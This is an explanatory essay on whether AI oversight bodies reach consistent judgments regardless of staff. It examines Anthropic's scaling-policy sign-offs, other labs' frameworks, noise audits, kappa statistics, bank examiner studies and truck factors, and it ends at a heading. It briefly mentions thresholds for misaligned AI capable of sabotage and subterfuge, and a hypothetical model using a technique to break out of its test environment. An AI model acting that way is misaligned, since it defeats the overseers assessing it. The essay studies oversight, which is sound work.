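# How AI oversight bodies can reach the same judgment whoever is on staff

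## Who judges AI systems, and where the written rules run out

AI oversight means deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to build, to use inside the company that built it, or to release. An oversight body is any group, inside or outside a company, whose judgment decides or influences whether a system may go ahead. Companies that train the most capable ("frontier") models run their own review groups. Governments run testing centres, and a few regulators have legal powers over developers. Independent evaluators, many of them nonprofits, examine models by agreement with the companies. Most of these bodies work from written rules, but the rules leave much for staff to decide, so a body might have reached a different judgment with different, equally qualified staff.

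### One sign-off, step by step

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, is dated November 9, 2026. In this technical report, which accompanies the model's release, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the safety policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the same threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress. Somebody had to make each of these judgments, and both can be true, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because the card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

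Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, sets out who judges the company's AI systems. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. In early November the company was considering a further revision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays TechCrunch. The policy's central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to cover all its released models and the riskier internal ones. When Anthropic releases a model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

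Anthropic's subject-matter experts first assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then comment, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. Some trusted outsiders usually comment too, and Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews the risk assessment. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the policy, these two make the "ultimate determination" of whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the development or release plans that depend on it. The procedure has no tie-breaker if they disagree.

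The two inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after approval. The trust is a group of financially disinterested trustees who generally elect a majority of the board, under the structure described in Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026). The board and the trust must themselves approve a report when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the case for going ahead. The marginal risk argument is that Anthropic's systems look less risky once one counts the dangers that other companies' systems pose anyway. Deciding whether the argument plays a major role also takes judgment.

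Dario Amodei is the chief executive. Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, a fellow co-founder, in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. The officer approves development and release decisions, reviews major contracts, ensures the policy has enough resources, receives reports of non-compliance, proposes changes to the policy, and is responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The person who approves a model under a rule therefore also decides what the rule means, and can join the chief executive in proposing new wording to the board. Roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but does not review the substance of the decisions. An auditor could therefore confirm that every step was followed without learning whether another officer would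 have decided the same way.

### Who decides elsewhere

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to accept it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In the framework's first version, from December 2023, members of the advisory group other than its chair served one-year terms, and leadership could reappoint them for continuity.

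A separate post, Head of Preparedness, is responsible for preparing for severe risks. In February 2026 Altman gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, and Mint's *'Things to move fast'* quotes him calling Scandinaro "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere, for this role". If he is right, the appointment is good news for OpenAI, but it also shows the difficulty, because the work would go less well under anyone else.

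Google DeepMind tells outsiders less about who makes the decision. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels", points at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The model can go into general release only after the appropriate governance function inside the company finds the case adequate. An earlier version, from February 2025, gave examples of the bodies involved, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Because these are councils rather than named posts, a reader of the framework cannot tell which individuals would have to approve a release.

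Unlike these three companies, which judge their own products, the European Commission's AI Office has legal authority to judge other companies' products. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission exercises it through the office. Providers don't need a licence before release, but since August 2, 2026, officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves or through experts they appoint, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. The Commission formally makes the binding decisions, but they rest on assessments by the staff of the office, whose first head,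 from 2024, was Lucilla Sioli. Officials can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", and the Act leaves them to decide how serious and how well substantiated that concern must be.

### Gap-filling

All four arrangements leave people to decide some cases that the written rules do not settle. Gap-filling means settling such a case by personal judgment, and it is usually undramatic. In an October 2024 self-review, available on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) reported that staff had replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of models' autonomy with tasks they thought better. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required a formal amendment first. Staff picked a reading and went ahead, and the tests were probably better as a result.

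Some gaps in written rules come from the words themselves. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the "open texture" of rules, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but the word doesn't settle whether a bicycle or an electric toy car is one, so an official has to choose.

Anthropic's threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" (systems that might pursue goals nobody intended) also leaves borderline cases open. It applies to AI that is "highly relied on", with "extensive access" to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, such that serious sabotage is "plausible". Webull reported that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems. Two careful readers could disagree about whether a company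 highly relies on a model if engineers review what it writes. The threshold still settles some cases, as Hart accepted that rules do. A model that cannot write working code falls short of it on any reading. The difficulty is with borderline cases, and frontier models tend to be among them.

Other gaps open because nobody foresaw the case. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot picture every combination of facts, so they have not yet decided what they want in the unusual ones. Anthropic ran into this with its threshold for automated research. One way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with AI doing the research. The policy's drafters illustrate the pace with "effective scaleup", which is growth in computing power multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. If the baseline is ninefold growth a year, doubling the pace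 means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Suppose that without AI tools progress would have slowed to threefold a year, and that the tools bring it back up to ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, yet the field is moving no faster than it did before. The drafters considered this kind of case in the July 2026 revision and decided that the company would not have crossed the threshold, because they wanted it to catch the onset of runaway self-improvement. Under the current wording, the pace must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from the period before AI contributed much. The drafters added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

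The November determination also left unclear which model, if any, now counts as "highly capable" under the policy. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Several duties apply to such a model, including a compulsory outside review if the public report on it is heavily redacted. But Anthropic's finding that the threshold had been met was based on an expected pace, not on a particular model, and came one day after it stated that its newest released model had not met the threshold. The policy's definition does not resolve this, and interpreting the policy is the officer's job.

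A rule can also be clear when the facts are uncertain. In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. The model scored so high on most of the company's tests that they no longer measured anything useful. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to conclude that the model could not, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic conceded that month that ruling out the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

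METR's researchers later spent months examining internal figures at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. They estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The policy's threshold is two times, well inside that range, so the additional data did not settle whether it had been met. The researchers wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the published version had "multiple plausible interpretations".

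People interpreted the threshold differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold already looked crossed. At about the same time, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later it said it had, based on expectations rather than anything it had observed in current models. Both were applying the same few lines of text, but this is an imperfect comparison of their judgment, because they had different evidence and different stakes, and a prospectus carries legal duties that a public comment does not.

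### Why capable people are both the remedy and the problem

Anthropic left this room for judgment on purpose. Earlier versions of its policy listed the controls that each level of danger would call for. The company later found such lists "overly rigid" for future models and now prefers to specify the kind of argument a developer should be able to make. It acknowledges the drawback that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

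Leaving decisions to people's judgment can work well when the people are good. On November 30, 2026, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei said the company was holding itself to a higher standard, and that the delay helped it put more staff on security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit but requires a pause only in a few narrow circumstances. Under the same policy, a different chief executive could probably have started pretraining in November.

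This problem can arise without anyone behaving badly, and removing the discretion would also have removed the delay. Capable people make a rule with little detail work, so the result depends on who they are and whether they stay.

Dependence on who is on staff differs from bias, corruption or political pressure. If every member of a review group owns shares in the company and leans towards release, or a minister has let a testing centre know that no domestic model is to fail, the verdicts will be bad in the same direction whoever is on duty. They may still be perfectly consistent, in the sense that the same case gets the same judgment whichever qualified person handles it. McCandlish and Kaplan are both co-founders of a company that went public in November 2026. If a founder's interest in the company's success tilts an officer's judgment, replacing one of them with the other will not correct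 it.

Two honest, independent and well-informed reviewers can interpret "dramatic acceleration" differently and disagree about whether a model has crossed that threshold, so how the model is treated can depend on who reviews it. Safeguards against conflicts of interest don't prevent this, even sensible ones such as Anthropic's rule excluding external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone who works there.

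## Consistency: what it means, how to measure it, and how often it is missing

An oversight body is consistent if it gives a case the same judgment whoever handles it. A consistent body can still be wrong. If every reviewer on a panel has the same blind spot about how a model might help someone make a pathogen, they will all pass the same dangerous model. But a body whose reviewers reach opposite verdicts on the same case can't be reliably accurate, because one of the verdicts is wrong. Consistency is much easier to check than accuracy. It may take years to learn whether a release decision was right, but a body can find out within a week whether a second reviewer would have made the same decision.

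### Bias and noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave what is now the standard account of such disagreement in *Noise* (2021). Imagine that several people judge the same case and that the true answer later comes out. Each person's error is their judgment minus the truth. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, or how widely they scatter around that average. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the mean squared error, which is the sum of two parts:

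mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Say a model's true risk is 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and three reviewers score it 4, 6 and 7. Their errors are −1, 1 and 2, so the mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2. The average error is 0.67, so bias² is 0.44, and the other 1.56 is noise². If the true risk had been 9, bias² would have been 11.1, but noise² would still have been 1.56, because it depends only on how far apart the scores are. A body can therefore measure its noise without knowing the true risk.

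The equation weights overestimates and underestimates equally. This is a simplification here, since passing a dangerous model probably does far more harm than delaying a safe one. But it correctly keeps errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. A body that is too lenient with one model and too strict with another has made two mistakes, even if its average strictness is right.

Kahneman and colleagues divide noise further. Level noise is variation because some reviewers are stricter than others on average. Pattern noise is variation because reviewers rank or weigh particular cases differently. Their squares add up too:

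noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

In this invented example, three reviewers score the risk of four models:

| Reviewer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |

A and B put the models in the same order, but B always scores two points higher. C's average is between theirs, but C thinks model 2 is riskier than model 3, while A and B think the reverse. The total variance is 1.11, which is the average of the variances of the three scores for each model (0.67, 1.56, 1.56 and 0.67). The level part is the variance of the reviewers' own averages, 0.67. The pattern part is the remaining 0.44, all of which comes from models 2 and 3.

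If a score of 7 triggers extra safeguards, model 1 never gets them and model 4 always does. Model 2 gets them only if C is the reviewer, and model 3 only if B is. Adding a point to A's scores and taking one from B's corrects for strictness and removes 60% of the variance. But a body that knows only which of its reviewers are strict would miss that the outcome for models 2 and 3 still depends on the reviewer. After the correction, model 2 still gets safeguards only if C reviews it, and model 3 gets them only if A or B does.

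A body could also keep the same officer for a decade and still be inconsistent, because one person can judge the same case differently on different days, depending on tiredness, mood or what they looked at just before. Kahneman and colleagues call this occasion noise and count it as part of pattern noise. If everyone judges each case only once, nobody can tell occasion noise from a reviewer's lasting views. C's ranking of models 2 and 3 might reflect a settled opinion about what makes a model dangerous, or C might rank them differently next week. A bad mood that affects every score in one sitting will look like strictness.

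### How to run a noise audit

In a noise audit, several reviewers judge the same cases separately and an organiser compares their answers. The organiser first collects cases, preferably real ones from the past. Most are close enough to a threshold that the answer isn't obvious, because easy cases make a body look good and reveal little. An AI oversight body could use old evaluation files, altered enough that reviewers don't recognise the model.

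Every reviewer gets the same file. Otherwise they may disagree because they know different things, as in the dispute over Anthropic's research threshold. Reviewers then work alone, since people who confer tend to move towards the view of whoever spoke first. They give a score, a verdict and their reasons. It also helps to ask for scores on separate questions, such as how capable the model is and how strong its safeguards are, so that the organiser can see whether reviewers disagreed about those questions or about how to combine the answers. The organiser should send a few cases again some weeks later, altered so that reviewers don't recognise them, to detect occasion noise.

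Before anyone sees the results, the body's leaders should write down how much disagreement they expect. Kahneman and colleagues describe an audit in which underwriters at an insurance company priced the same risks. Executives typically guessed that two underwriters would differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

The organiser can then calculate level and pattern noise as in the example above, and count how many verdicts would change if a different person reviewed the case. With few people and cases, the variance estimates will be rough, but the count is still useful.

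An audit of individuals can mislead when a group makes the decision. At Anthropic, for example, disagreements among the experts who draft a risk assessment might cancel out before the final decision, or the two people who make that decision might add disagreements of their own. A fuller test would give the same file to two separate groups, but this is expensive and few bodies have a second group.

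No AI oversight body appears to have published a noise audit of its safety decisions, although a small audit could easily have escaped notice. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 collected some of the data such an audit would need, but answers to one question about one model can't show whether the people who disagree are stricter in general or just see that model differently.

### What kappa measures

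When reviewers sort cases into categories instead of scoring them, researchers usually report a kappa. Cohen's kappa compares two reviewers. It is the agreement between them beyond what chance would produce, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 models as dangerous. They both flag 3 and both clear 83, so they agree on 86% of the models, but on only 3 of the 17 that at least one of them flagged. Two people flagging 10% at random would agree on 82% on average (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22.

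Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By a convention from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, though the two called their cut-offs arbitrary.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases as well as on how often reviewers agree. If the two reviewers had each flagged half the models and still agreed on 86%, their kappa would have been 0.72. The ordinary version counts a near miss as a full disagreement, and no version shows who was right. A group's kappa can also hide poor agreement between two of its members. In the invented example, Fleiss' kappa for the yes-or-no verdicts is 0.31. A's kappa is 0.5 with both B and C, but B and C agree with each other no more often than they would by chance.

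In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) used both kappas on the EU AI Act. They broke the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, and four raters sorted each one by whether it mainly addressed a risk specific to AI, demanded a process or demanded documents. Fleiss' kappa was 0.69. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, depending on the pair of raters and the category. Agreement was weakest, at 0.61 for the group, on whether a requirement addressed an AI-specific risk, the question that took the most expertise.

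The conditions favoured agreement. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution. They had practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing their differences and revising the instructions until their agreement passed 0.61, and this practice probably raised the final figure. Schnitzer and colleagues say that agreement within such a group shows that people can apply the instructions reproducibly, not that they apply them correctly. Sorting sentences by topic is also much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, so a release panel without such practice might well do worse.

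Some organisers of peer review have rerun whole decisions. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees. The programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of the papers, so committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 38%, which puts kappa at about 0.3. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on about 23%.

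Grant reviewers did even worse in a study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018). The 43 reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different ones. However, all 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they may have differed little in quality. Reviewers of frontier models close to a threshold face a similar problem, because they have to separate cases that really are alike.

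### Two bank supervisors, one rulebook

Unlike AI oversight, bank supervision produces thousands of comparable judgments and rotates reviewers among cases. US examiners visit each bank every 12 to 18 months. They rate it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, known together as CAMELS, and give it a composite rating on the same scale. A composite of 1 or 2 means the bank is healthy, while a 3 or worse brings much stricter supervision. The rating also affects what the bank pays for deposit insurance and whether it can merge or open branches.

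At many banks, state and federal supervisors take turns on a schedule fixed by law. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) used that schedule to compare them. Because a bank's condition doesn't affect whose turn it is, a lasting gap between the two agencies' ratings of the same bank must come from the agencies. The study found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset this by upgrading more often. Banks also reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal supervisors.

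State supervisors were probably too lenient with at least some banks, because their leniency towards a bank predicted severe distress there later. Agarwal and colleagues traced the gap between the agencies to how much each cared about the local economy and to differences in staff and funding. They found no support for the idea that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in the industry. Each agency therefore had something like its own bias, but a bank that alternated between them experienced level noise, because its rating could change depending on which agency's turn it was.

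CSBS (2018), the association of state bank supervisors, objected that the researchers had misunderstood joint examinations. It said that both agencies settle the rating together in these examinations and very rarely fail to agree. It added that supervisors can change a rating between examinations, and often did during the financial crisis. One critic told American Banker, in *Are State Regulators Too Lax*, that the study was biased because two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. But ratings are confidential, so the outside academics could not have done the study without colleagues who had access.

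Later data allow a more direct comparison in the smaller set of cases where both agencies examined a bank at the same time and reported separately. *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise* (2025), an economist's slides discussing the newer research at a European Central Bank conference, reports that the two agencies' ratings differed in 28% of these cases. If agencies tend to report separately when they can't agree, that figure overstates how often they would disagree in general.

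### One examiner or another

The newer research follows individual examiners. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) later revised *Noisy Experts?* as *Weighted Noise*, which by September 2025 covered 14,679 examinations by 2,407 lead examiners between 1998 and 2020. The April 2024 version covers 13,020 examinations and gives figures for each step of the argument.

Within each state, agencies rotate lead examiners among banks as far as workloads allow. The researchers predicted each rating from the bank's accounts, the state and the date, and they call the gap between the actual and predicted rating discretion. Discretion includes the examiner's own habits as well as real knowledge that isn't in the accounts, which economists call soft information. Nobody can separate the two in a single examination. But under rotation no examiner should keep drawing the banks with the worst hidden problems,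 so if someone's ratings are persistently harsher than predicted, the harshness comes from the examiner. The researchers also checked whether strict examiners were getting weaker banks. They found no link between an examiner's strictness and the banks' accounts or how their existing loans later performed.

Examiners differed considerably in strictness. After a correction for chance, the standard deviation of their strictness was 0.135 rating points, compared with 0.48 for a single bank's ratings over time. Whether examiners worked for a federal or state agency explained little of this variation, since the spread was about as wide within each group.

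In simulations, a bank that would otherwise have received a healthy 2 had a 4.2% chance per examination of an unsatisfactory rating because of who examined it, and a 5.0% chance of an undeserved 1. If a bank deserved a 2 at ten examinations in a row and drew a new examiner independently each time, it would have about a 35% chance of at least one unsatisfactory rating. For comparison with the 4.2% figure, only 6.7% of banks with a 2 moved to a 3 at the next examination for any reason, so many downgrades of healthy banks may reflect a change of examiner rather than a change in the bank.

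To measure the effect of a harsher rating, the researchers used only the part of each rating that they could predict from how strict the examiner had been with other banks. Comparing banks with good and bad ratings would have been misleading, because weak banks get bad ratings. A rating one point worse led a bank to raise its capital ratio by 1.79 percentage points within a year, 24% of the median, and to cut its loan growth by 9.68 points. The effects stayed about the same size for two to three years.

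However, two examiners usually differ by far less than one point. Replacing an average examiner with one who is a standard deviation stricter would raise the capital ratio by only about 0.24 points on average. Because ratings are whole numbers, most banks would see no change and a few would see the full effect.

Where ratings were harder to predict, banks held more capital and lent less than similar banks elsewhere, apparently as a precaution. Agarwal and colleagues count this among the harms of noise, but it may be partly a benefit. Repullo noted that noise encourages prudence, and Buch (2025), chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, made a similar point in *Discussant remarks*. An AI developer unsure which reviewer it will face might likewise build in a wider safety margin, though it might also look for ways to be assigned a lenient reviewer.

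### Where examiners disagree, and whether limits help

Examiners don't have to combine the six component ratings by a set formula. On average they gave management 49% of the total weight, with asset quality next at 15%. Management is also one of the hardest components to predict from a bank's accounts, since examiners judge it largely from what they see and hear on their visit. The strictest quarter of examiners gave management 37% more weight than the most lenient quarter.

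In the revised version, Agarwal and colleagues list three causes of disagreement. Examiners treat even fairly objective issues as subjective, they put the most weight on the most subjective issues, and they use different weights even when they agree on the issues themselves. The third cause matters for any body that tries to reach agreement one question at a time, because two reviewers could agree on how much Anthropic relies on a model, what it can access and how capable it is of subterfuge, and still disagree on whether these facts make serious sabotage "plausible".

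The researchers found that examiners' ratings, despite their noise, predicted which banks would deteriorate better than a formula that used only the banks' accounts. Examiners' personal judgment therefore contained real information. More flexible machine-learning models beat the ratings at narrow forecasting tasks, but they didn't reproduce the supervisors' overall assessments.

The researchers got better results from a milder change, in which they kept the examiners' component ratings but fixed the weights, cutting management's share to 29%. The resulting composite predicted the performance of existing loans slightly better than the examiners' own composite did. It was worse at predicting the bank's next rating, perhaps because the next examiner starts from the previous composite. Examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings were no better at forecasting trouble than those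 who stayed close to them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that moderate limits on discretion can reduce noise without losing accuracy, and compare these limits to the US sentencing guidelines, which constrain judges without removing their discretion.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the evidence that examiners differ. The gain from fixed weights was small, and Repullo pointed out that the difference in forecasting between examiners who used more and less discretion was only marginally significant. Repullo also objected that soft information is an imperfect signal, so nobody can cleanly separate it from noise. Even identical, unbiased examiners would give ratings that depart from the accounts whenever they learned something on a visit, which is a good reason not to treat every large departure as noise. This objection weakens the findings on strictness less, because under rotation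 new information should push an examiner's ratings up about as often as down.

Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, illustrates how fixed weights might make ratings less accurate. Before the collapse, examiners had given it a 3 for management, a 2 for every other component, and a 3 overall. With a 29% weight on management, its composite would have been 2.29, which rounds to 2, a healthy rating. With the 56% weight that examiners had used on average since the financial crisis, it would have been 2.56, which rounds to 3. One bank is weak evidence of how fixed weights would perform on average, but this was an important one to rate correctly.

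US regulators have nonetheless proposed moving towards limits. In May 2026 the council that coordinates them proposed a revision that would tie ratings more closely to what materially affects a bank's finances and reduce the influence of the management rating (FFIEC, 2026). Bank Director's *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp* reports that some people fear this will discourage senior examiners from using judgment they developed in past crises.

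Discretion makes an oversight body less consistent only when qualified colleagues would use it differently. At the European Central Bank, a formula produces a first score, and supervisors may adjust it within a set range. A separate team then compares the results across banks to find outliers. In *The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements*, Buch described research by two of the bank's staff, since published as Oprica and Bobeică (2026). The research found that supervisors tended to adjust scores in similar ways when they saw the same warning signs.

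The American percentages don't carry over to AI oversight. The study left out the largest banks, which have no regular rotation of examiners, and rotation stops for troubled banks, as discussion slides from Columbia SIPA (2026) note. Frontier developers resemble the excluded banks because they are few and complex, and much the same people review them each time. But the bank examiners differed even though they were full-time professionals with about 14 years' service on average, at least a year of training and a common rating system. Reviewers of AI systems mostly have newer rules and far less practice with them, so they probably differ at least as much.

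### When one reviewer knows more

Some disagreement is valuable. Suppose two experts read the same file on a model whose true risk is 8. One has spent years studying cyberattacks, spots a technique in the transcripts that would let the model break out of its test environment, and scores the model 8. The other misses the technique and scores the model 4.

This is still inconsistency, because the model's treatment depends on who is on duty. In some such cases the second expert wasn't qualified, and the body should have sent the file to someone else. But if the body counts every reviewer who turns out to be wrong as unqualified, it will by definition find no inconsistency among qualified reviewers, even though it still issues wrong verdicts.

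Choosing a remedy is difficult. The first expert correctly scores the model 8 and the second scores it 4, so the mean squared error is 8, half from bias and half from noise. If the body averages the two scores, it gets 6 every time. This removes the noise and cuts the mean squared error to 4, but the threshold is 7, so the model never gets its safeguards. If joint training teaches the first expert to score like the second, both give it a 4 and the mean squared error doubles to 16. If the first expert explains the technique and the second then sees it too, both give it an 8 and no error remains. In a repeat of the noise audit, the experts would still be four points apart if the body had only averaged their scores, and they would agree perfectly whether both had settled on 4 or on 8.

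A second round of scoring can help show why reviewers disagree. After scoring separately, the reviewers exchange evidence and reasons, then score again on their own. If their scores converge because one pointed out a fact the other had missed, the disagreement came from missing information. If they still disagree when both have the same facts, they are probably weighing those facts differently or applying different standards. Reviewers also defer to senior or confident colleagues, so the organiser should ask what changed their minds.

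Differences in skill can look like differences in strictness. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists diagnosing pneumonia in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). Missing a case is worse than raising a false alarm, so a radiologist who is less able to tell which patients have pneumonia has good reason to flag more of them. Skill accounted for roughly two-fifths of the variation in diagnoses, and improving it did more good than imposing a uniform guideline. Similarly, an AI reviewer who blocks an unusual number of models may be unsure which ones are dangerous, and telling that reviewer to be more lenient would only let more dangerous models through. Hospitals can eventually check diagnoses against what happened to the patients, but AI oversight bodies have few such outcomes to learn from, so they depend much more on the reasons reviewers give.

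## Key-person dependence: what organisations lose when people leave

If only the reviewer knows the reasons for a judgment, the oversight body loses those reasons when the reviewer resigns. Key-person dependence means that a body does some part of its work worse, or cannot do it at all, once a particular person is gone. A noise audit can easily miss this. If one specialist has judged every model's hacking ability for five years, the verdicts may be perfectly consistent, and the audit has no second specialist to compare them with. The body learns how much it depended on the specialist only when it has to judge a model without them.

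### What a departing reviewer takes

When a reviewer leaves, an organisation can lose their skill, unwritten knowledge of past decisions, working relationships, and personal authority to say no. Documents preserve some of these much better than others.

Much of a reviewer's skill is hard to write down. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) presents a method from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company that runs nuclear plants. The method separates explicit knowledge, which fits in manuals and drawings, from tacit knowledge such as insight and judgment, which people pass on mostly by talking and working together. In AI testing, the steps for running a hacking test are explicit, but recognising from a transcript that a model failed because the test software broke, and not because it lacked the ability, is mostly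 tacit. TVA uses a questionnaire to ask departing staff about tacit knowledge, including which sounds or readings seem to indicate a fault but are routine. Their answers help a successor with known cases, but recognising new ones takes practice.

Knowledge of past decisions is easier to keep if somebody writes it down at the time. Anthropic published how its staff had read the ambiguous rule on replacing test tasks, so a newcomer can look it up. If the staff had only discussed it among themselves, the next person might have read the rule the other way without knowing the question had come up before.

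A departing reviewer can leave a list of contacts, but the list won't make those people trust a stranger. An experienced reviewer may know which engineer will give a frank account of a failed training run. Some employees also link groups that otherwise have no contact. According to the University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs*, management researchers call these links "structural hole bridges" and expect losing such a person to hurt an organisation more than losing someone whose contacts colleagues share.

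Authority is the hardest thing to hand over. A charter can give an official the power to block a release, but the official's reputation, seniority and perhaps ability to find another job determine whether they dare to use it and whether the chief executive takes the objection seriously. A successor may need years to build the same standing.

### The truck factor

Software developers measure key-person dependence with the "truck factor", the smallest number of people who would have to be hit by a truck (or quit) to put a project in serious trouble. People worried about this before the term existed. In 1994 an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a fictitious report of the death of Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, to the Python mailing list. People at a meeting had objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on him.

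Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculated the number from a project's recorded history. They first scored how well each developer knows each file of code:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × C + 0.164 × own changes − 0.321 × ln(1 + others' changes)

C is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. If Ana creates a file and changes it 10 times, and Ben changes it 20 times, Ana scores 5.05 and Ben scores 5.80. A developer counts as an author of the file if they score at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the file's top score. Ana and Ben both qualify, so the file still has an author if either leaves.

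The algorithm then removes the developer who is an author of the most files, checks how many files still have an author, and repeats. It stops when fewer than half do, and the number of people removed is the truck factor. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) notes that this algorithm outperformed two others in a comparison.

Avelino and colleagues estimated the truck factor of 133 popular projects. It was 1 in 34% of them and 2 in another 31%, but 57 for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The result depends heavily on what is counted as part of the project. Homebrew, a tool for installing software, had a truck factor of 250 when the researchers included thousands of short installation recipes, and 2 when they left them out.

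The researchers also asked developers whether their project would be in trouble if it lost the people the algorithm had identified. Developers agreed for 24 projects, partly agreed for 6, and disagreed for 27, with those who disagreed mostly thinking that others could take over. One developer objected that the real danger is the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic system can detect unless all of a project's communication is public.

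Later research gives the optimists some support. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects and found 315 that had lost all their truck-factor developers. New people took over 128 of them, or 41%. *Myth* (2024) goes further and calls it a myth that losing core developers is critical. It cites research by Calefato and colleagues in which developers who abandoned a project had a 35% to 55% chance of coming back. But open-source projects are easier to rescue because anyone can read the code and start contributing. An AI oversight body works with confidential evidence, so a volunteer can't simply take over a reviewer's work.

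Avelino's rule about half the files also needs changing for oversight. Under that rule, a review board that covers five risk domains with one expert each has a truck factor of 3, since two departures leave 60% of the domains covered and three leave 40%. But if every model needs a judgment in all five domains, the board can't complete a review after a single departure, so its truck factor is really 1, the number of experts in the domain with the fewest.

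### How nuclear plants score the risk

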